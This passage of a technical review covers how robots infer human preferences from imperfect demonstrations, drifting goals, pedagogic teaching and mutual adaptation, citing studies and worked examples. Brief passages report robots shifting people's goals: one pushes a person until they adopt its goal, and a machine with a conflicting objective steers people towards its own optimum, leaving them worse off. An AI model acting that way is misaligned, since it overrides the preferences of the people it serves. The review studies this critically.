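The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars regardless of reward. The short-sighted drivers merged there only if they did not care much about speed. Otherwise they tried to overtake by going off the road, which revealed their preference.

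These advantages disappear if the robot has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat irrational people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its conclusions could be worse than the belief it started with. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because they didn't look enough steps ahead to consider a larger one. A robot with the Boltzmann model would infer that the small reward was worth nearly as much to them as the large one.

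An approximate model was often good enough. A robot given the kind of irrationality but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choices. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, but they tested none of this with real people.

### Keeping every reward that fits

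A robot can also assume only a limit on how much reward a person's errors lose, without modelling the errors themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator k a declared limit ε_k. The robot keeps every reward under which that demonstrator's behaviour is at most ε_k worse than the best possible. With several demonstrators, it keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the limits, which form the *feasible reward set*.

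Take the person with the 40% habit, and fix the size of θ at 1, so that they want the cup either further from the laptop (+1) or nearer to it (−1). The average loss per carry depends on which of these is true:

| Position of the laptop | Loss if θ = +1 | Loss if θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the straight path | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| On the other side | 0.16 | 0.84 |

With the laptop beside the straight path and a limit of 0.6, the robot keeps both preferences. It has learned nothing, but a Boltzmann learner would have settled on the wrong one. When the laptop moves to the other side, the same limit rules out −1 and leaves the truth. (Given both positions equally often, the Boltzmann learner would also get the sign right, with an estimate of 0.57.)

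The limits have to be correct. A limit of 0.5 would eliminate the true preference as soon as the robot saw the first position, and no later data could restore it. After the robot had seen both positions, no candidates would be left, which would at least alert the designer. A limit of 0.9 would keep the true preference but would not exclude any other candidates.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the limits are correct, new demonstrators can only shrink the set and never remove the true reward. They also prove that several poor demonstrators can together identify the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if none of them comes close to that behaviour. This requires each wrong reward to violate the limit of at least one demonstrator whose real loss is close to the declared limit, so correct but generous limits are not enough.

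They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew a single portal, so adding demonstrators increased coverage but not quality. In the other, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

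| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Growing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The maximum entropy method hardly improved when every demonstrator was equally ignorant, because it treated their shared failure to use most portals as a preference. In another experiment, a small language model was trained to score answers to arithmetic problems from up to five demonstrators, who each knew how to use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 75% of cases. With maximum entropy, the average was 32%, worse than guessing.

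Even with correct limits, the feasible set usually contains many rewards, including one that gives every action the same value, so the robot has to choose among them. In these experiments, it chose the reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline assumed to be much worse, so the choice still relied on an assumption about competence. The demonstrators must also share the same preferences, but members of one household may not.

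When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring how well the learned reward performs. This requires an independent measure of performance, which a robot seldom has while it is still learning how someone wants their coffee carried. Kim and colleagues leave online learning to future work.

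## How fast can the robot learn, and can it keep up with a person who changes?

A proof that the estimate eventually converges is of limited use if the robot has only fifteen seconds to learn. Before an autonomous car meets another driver, the method of Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) calculates the shortest and longest time the car could take to infer that driver's intention.

One method treats the person and the robot's estimate as a single system. Its *joint state* z combines the person's physical state, such as position and heading, with the robot's estimate or belief. A human action changes both, because it moves the person and gives the robot new evidence. The designer chooses a target set, such as all joint states in which the robot is at least 90% sure of the true intention, then uses *reachability analysis*, a technique from control engineering, to work out which human actions would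 take the system there.

Let l(z) be the distance from z to the target set, counted as negative inside the set. For the best case, the *value function* V(t, z) is the lowest l that the system can still reach if it is in state z at time t. At the final time, V equals l. The calculation then works backwards:

V(t, z) = min { l(z), min over u of V(t + Δt, f(z, u)) }

Here f(z, u) is the joint state after the human action u, and Δt is the time between observations. The *time to learn* is the shortest horizon for which V is zero or less at the starting state. The minimum over u describes a person who teaches the robot as quickly as possible. Replacing it with a maximum gives the worst case, in which the person delays the robot's learning for as long as possible.

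If a person could take any action, they might keep the robot from ever learning their intention. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore allow only actions that have at least some threshold probability δ under the Boltzmann model with the true intention.

In the laptop example with β = 1, a person who wants to avoid the laptop slips on 27% of carries, and a robot that starts from even odds needs three more detours than slips to be 90% sure. Setting δ = 0.3 rules out slips, so the robot takes three carries in both the best and worst cases. With δ = 0.2, slips are allowed, and in the worst case the robot never learns. If the robot starts with only a 0.1 belief that the person wants to avoid the laptop, even the best case takes five carries.

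Because of the threshold, learning can take longer than the calculated worst case. With δ = 0.3 it usually will, because a Boltzmann-rational person takes three detours in a row only 39% of the time. The calculation also has to cover every joint state, which is feasible for a car with a position, a heading and one belief, but not for an arm with fourteen positions and velocities.

### Turning left across traffic

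In the driving simulation, an autonomous car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, while an oncoming driver may go straight or turn left. The car can guard against both possibilities throughout, which is safe but slow. A *contingency planner* instead guards against both until a chosen branching time, then follows a plan that guards against only one. If the car hasn't inferred the driver's intention by then, it may have no safe plan left.

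Bajcsy and colleagues computed the worst-case time to reach 90% confidence in each intention, with δ = 0.27, and set the branching time to the longer of the two. They compared this with a guessed branching time of 0.33 seconds. The table shows averages over several starting speeds and both intentions. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to goal (m) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
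|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | – | 6.88 | 0.73 |
| Guessed time | Correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| Guessed time | Even | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| Guessed time | Wrong | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| Worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Worst-case time | Even | 3.42 | 0.55 |
| Worst-case time | Wrong | 5.25 | 0.54 |

Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap above half a metre whatever the starting belief, and the car still got closer to its goal than when it guarded against both intentions throughout. However, the standard deviations of the gaps, 0.77 to 0.88 metres, were larger than the averages, so some runs may still have ended in a collision. Bajcsy and colleagues included the guessed time, which allowed fewer than four observation intervals, to show what an uninformed choice can do. A later guess might also have been safe.

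### Where learning starts

The same analysis shows how soon a robot could detect that its model of a person is wrong. In a simulated bookshop, the robot expects a pedestrian to walk to the door and considers two values of β, where 1 means the model explains their movements and 0 means it doesn't. From even odds, the best-case time to become 90% sure that β = 0 ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian started. It was shortest in the open space near the door, where they can walk away from it, and longest in a cramped corner, where every step that avoids the furniture is ambiguous. A pedestrian walking at 0.6 metres per second from that corner could cover 1.6 metres before the robot could be 90% sure, so it should keep further away from people in tight spaces. Detection takes longer if the robot starts out more confident in its model.

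The method also produces the movements that teach the robot fastest or slowest. In a simulated living room, a person who wanted to quickly reveal their destination veered towards it at once, and one who wanted to conceal it zigzagged.

Bajcsy and colleagues also used the analysis to choose a starting estimate for a gradient learner. A pedestrian's reward gives a weight of w to distance from obstacles and 1 − w to distance from the goal. When the robot's estimate started at w = 0.9, it needed about 4.7 seconds, or 19 observations, to reach 0.1. From w = 0.25, it could reach any other weight in under 2.2 seconds. Obstacles blocked the pedestrian's direct path, so even someone who cared mostly about the goal had to begin by moving around them. This movement did little to correct a robot that already believed the person disliked obstacles. These are best-case times. Some sequence of actions could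 teach the robot that quickly, but a real person might not produce it.

### Keeping up with a changing preference

So far, θ* has stayed fixed. But a person who has just seen a spill may want the cup a little lower on every carry. In the rule with a single weight, the person's correction is ke + w, where k is how strongly they respond to the error e and w is a random mistake. If θ* also moves by v after each push, the error becomes

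e′ = (1 − αk)e − αw + v

On average, it settles where e = v/(αk). A higher learning rate reduces this lag but passes on more of the person's noise. For k = 1, mistakes with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a preference that moves by 0.02 per push:

| Learning rate α | Average lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
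| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best learning rate α is about 0.3. While α is small, the best rate is proportional to the two-thirds power of the drift speed v, so if a preference drifts eight times as fast, the best rate is about four times as high. The best rate also depends on k, how strongly the person responds, because at the same learning rate the robot lags twice as far behind someone who responds half as strongly.

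A falling learning rate is a bad choice when θ* keeps moving, although it guarantees convergence when θ* is fixed. With k = 1 and α = 1/t, the estimate is an average of everything the person has shown the robot. After 100 pushes, θ* has moved by 2, the estimate is about 1 behind, and the gap is still growing.

A robot that assumes a fixed preference has similar trouble with a sudden change of mind. Suppose the person takes the detour around the laptop 20 times, then stops caring about the laptop. At β = 1, the robot needs to see 20 direct paths in a row to return to even odds. If it instead assumes a 5% chance that the preference changes between carries, its belief in "avoid" levels off at 0.97, and three direct paths bring it below one half. The drawback is that two slips in a row by someone who hasn't changed their mind reduce the belief to 0.57. StROL involves a similar trade-off.

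### People who are still finding out what they want

A person's choices can also change because they are learning their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game with several options, each with an unknown average reward. In each round, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to carry out, and only the person sees the reward.

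If the person already knows what they want and asks for the best option most often, the robot can carry out whichever option they have requested most. Its expected total regret then stays finite, however long the game lasts. But the same robot can leave someone who is still learning stuck with a worse option. Suppose the person knows that the usual path for the cup is worth 0.5 to them. A lower path would satisfy them 70% of the time, for an average value of 0.7, so there is a 30% chance that it disappoints them the first time they try it. If it does, and they always ask for the option with the best average so far, they will ask for the usual path every time from then on. A robot that breaks ties in favour of the latest request will never take the lower path again, and the person will lose an average of 0.2 per carry for ever.

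Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid the trap by trying every option now and then, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise following the most common request. This works if the person asks most often for whatever has been best on average so far.

In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, neural networks learned to assist five kinds of learner. The table shows how much the total reward changed with assistance, both when the robot had the correct model of the learner and when it assumed that the person already knew what they wanted and made only occasional random mistakes.

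| How the simulated person chooses | Correct model | Assumed to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal exploration | −0.71 | −1.50 |

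Under the wrong assumption, assistance was worse than no assistance in four of the five cases. In a separate test, the wrong assumption made the belief worse than the starting belief after only five choices for three of the five learners. Even the correct model slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

The person who switches after every failure learns poorly alone because they keep returning to bad options, but each request reveals whether the last option succeeded. In theory, a robot with this information can do as well as one that sees the rewards. In the simulations, the pair's regret was 3.5, against 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. More generally, regret with assistance was lower when a person's first five choices revealed more about the best option (r = −0.82). The results show that modelling human learning can matter a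 great deal, but they cannot establish which of these models fits real people, because no real people took part.

### People who are learning how the robot works

Someone new to a robot arm may underestimate its inertia, which would bias their early pushes. This bias may fade as they learn how the arm moves. With a constant learning rate, the early pushes count for less and less over time, but with a rate of 1/t (with k = 1), they count as much as later ones.

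*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) treats a person's understanding as the state of another dynamical system, which changes with what the person observes. The researchers fit a neural network to recordings of people learning, assuming that each person acts almost optimally given their current beliefs. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the robot's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic. The robot can then plan actions to improve the person's understanding.

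Tian and colleagues collected training data from 12 people and tested the method on another ten, who used hand gestures to steer a seven-jointed arm with a sideways bias that the researchers had added. When teaching, the robot executed an equal blend of its own action and the person's, and at first exaggerated the bias to make it easier to notice. People's commands were closer to optimal with teaching than when they practised alone (p = 0.001), but they didn't feel that they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the robot better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the interactions, at about a minute per attempt, were too short for people to notice a difference.

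They also simulated people whose goals could change. In one simulation, a person wanted to put an object in a tray, but only the robot knew which tray had room. A robot that modelled how the person learned pushed hard early on, until the person adopted its goal, and then had less to do. A robot that assumed a fixed goal eventually gave up and followed the person's commands. The first robot changed the person's mind because this lowered the task's cost function, though nobody had programmed it to do so. The researchers assumed that the robot knew best, which is reasonable when a tray is full but much less so when the task depends on a person's preference, such as how low they like their coffee carried.

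### People who teach on purpose

Losey and colleagues assume in their model that people have no reason to exaggerate a push in order to teach the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examine what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. A *literal* person acts on their preferences, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that would teach those preferences to a robot that interprets the actions literally. A literal robot is designed to learn from a literal person, and a pedagogic robot from a pedagogic person.

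Suppose two paths are equally long and only one passes over the laptop. A literal person who doesn't mind the laptop will take either, but a pedagogic one will take the path over it to show that this is allowed. If the person goes around the laptop, a robot that starts with even odds and assumes the person is literal will give "avoid" a probability of about two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic will be almost certain of "avoid", but that confidence is unjustified if the person was literal.

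Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mismatch is always the worse one. Let U be the payoff that the person and robot share, with the person written first:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it models. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. StROL's simulated people are pedagogic, but the ranking doesn't strictly apply to StROL because its original rule isn't the best response to a literal person.

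They then tested both robots on existing data from 60 people who moved through grids towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible rewards. Some participants earned points only for themselves. The others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly.

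One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal one.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. A model can predict actions well and still be worse for inferring preferences. Suppose three of nine recorded pushes are the same ambiguous push, made once by a person who wanted the cup low and twice by people who wanted it away from the laptop. The other six are unambiguous. A model that predicts those six well but treats the ambiguous push as equally likely under both preferences can fit the nine pushes better overall. A model that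 correctly makes the ambiguous push twice as likely when the person wants the cup away from the laptop is better for inference, even if it underestimates how common some of the unambiguous pushes are, because those pushes identify the preference anyway.

### Which convergence arguments still hold?

In all these cases, the person's next action depends on the robot's current estimate, or on what the robot did because of it. This dependence is not a problem by itself, since the correction ke in the scalar rule also depends on the estimate. The following table is a new comparison, based on what each proof in the earlier sections requires.

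| Argument | Person reacts to the estimate, θ* fixed | θ* changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every push reduces the error by at least a fixed fraction | Holds | The error stays bounded |
| Falling learning rate | Holds if the average push, given everything so far, still points clearly enough towards θ* | Fails under steady drift |
| Likelihood of the person's choices | Holds only if the human model includes the reaction | Holds only if the model includes the change |
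| Cutting away candidate weights | Holds if every correction points towards improvement | May already have discarded the new θ* |
| Regret under coactive learning | Holds, since the proof allows any sequence of corrections | The change counts as a shortfall |

In the first row, suppose each push removes at least a fraction p of the error's length and θ* moves by at most v per push. The error then eventually stays within about v/p. In the scalar rule without noise, p = αk, which gives the same lag as before.

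A person's reaction can still make the conditions fail. With α = 0.8, learning is stable at k = 1, but if the person exaggerates in order to teach and triples their pushes, αk rises to 2.4 and the estimate overshoots further each time. If the person loses patience instead, k falls over time. When k and the learning rate both fall as 1/t, their product falls as 1/t², and part of the error never disappears.

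### When both sides adapt

In *mutual adaptation*, as *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) defines it, the robot and the person both adjust their behaviour. Suppose that with each push the robot's estimate moves towards the person's preference by a fraction αk of the gap, and the person gets used to the robot, so that their preference moves towards the estimate by a fraction c. The gap is multiplied by 1 − αk − c each time. If it shrinks to zero, both sides end at

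(αk θ*(0) + c θ(0)) / (αk + c)

where θ*(0) and θ(0) are the starting values. If the person starts at 0.5, the robot at 0 and c = 0.1, they meet at 0.375 when αk = 0.3, but at 0.25 when αk = 0.1. A slow learner therefore gets more of its own way. The Lyapunov function falls to zero in both cases, although in the second the person has given up half of what they originally wanted.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, found experimentally that a machine's learning rate can change the outcome. Twenty people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on a hidden action by the machine, which used gradient descent on a different cost function. At the slowest rate, the person and the machine settled near a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains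 by changing its action alone. At the fastest rate, the machine responded almost immediately, so people could in effect choose its response. They settled near the best outcome for a person who moves first, and the bar was shorter than at the slowest rate.

In another experiment, with 20 different people, the machine repeatedly adjusted how strongly it reacted to the person so as to lower its own cost. People responded sensibly to each setting, but over time their actions moved towards the machine's optimum, which left them worse off. The machine did this without estimating their costs. Its objective was designed to conflict with theirs, unlike that of a robot that is only trying to learn θ*. A robot that is also rewarded for saving energy or finishing early would be closer to this case. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) concerns an algorithm meant to bring the repeated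 game to the person's optimum instead.

Mutual adaptation also makes a settled estimate harder to interpret. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot estimated people's cost parameters while it assisted their wrist movements. Twenty people each did five two-minute trials with assistance and five one-minute trials without. For a representative participant, the estimates levelled off after about 20 seconds, longer than the whole carry in the running example. Such an estimate may describe how the person behaves with this robot's help, which could differ from their behaviour with another robot.

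Some recent systems adapt by changing who leads. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, consider a robot and a person carrying an object between obstacles. The robot doesn't know exactly how the person perceives distance and risk. It considers a range of possible perceptions, and takes the share of them that favours a path as the probability that the person would choose it. The robot leads at first. Whenever the team heads away from paths that the person is likely to want, the robot adds to a running total of discomfort, G, which increases the person's *stubbornness*:

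φ = φ(0) exp(G/η)

A more tolerant person has a higher η. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the task. If φ(0) = 0.5, this happens when G reaches 0.69η. Mahmud and colleagues used feedback from 20 people to set model parameters, but showed the benefit of mutual adaptation in simulations. The robot calculates discomfort from the route and its assumptions about people in general, so it would start following two equally patient people at the same moment, even if they wanted opposite paths.

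*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports a test in which 32 people did seven rounds of a painting task with each of four robots. One robot adapted where it moved, one adapted when it acted, one adapted both and one adapted neither. Adapting where the robot moved significantly improved people's ratings of how fluently the team worked and how much it improved over time. It also reduced complaints that the robot got in the way. The researchers assigned part of the behaviour the robot adapted to, by telling half the participants to use their right hand for one step and the other half to use their left. The study is stronger evidence that people like a robot that adapts to them than that a robot can follow preferences that change because of it.

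To follow such a preference, a robot would need to know how the person is adapting. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examines an earlier experiment in which people controlled an interface with muscle signals while its decoder adapted to them. The experiment's method recovers how the person and decoder change together but cannot, in general, uniquely identify how the person adapts.

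The scalar rule has a similar ambiguity. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true weight is 0.5 and k = 1, so the person's correction is 0.3. Later, the estimate is still 0.2 but the correction is only 0.15. The person may now want a weight of 0.35, or may still want 0.5 but be tired and pushing half as hard. If the estimate then rises to 0.35, a person whose preference changed will stop pushing, while a tired person will still make a correction of 0.075. The robot can use this difference to tell the two cases apart only if the person doesn't change again while the estimate is rising.
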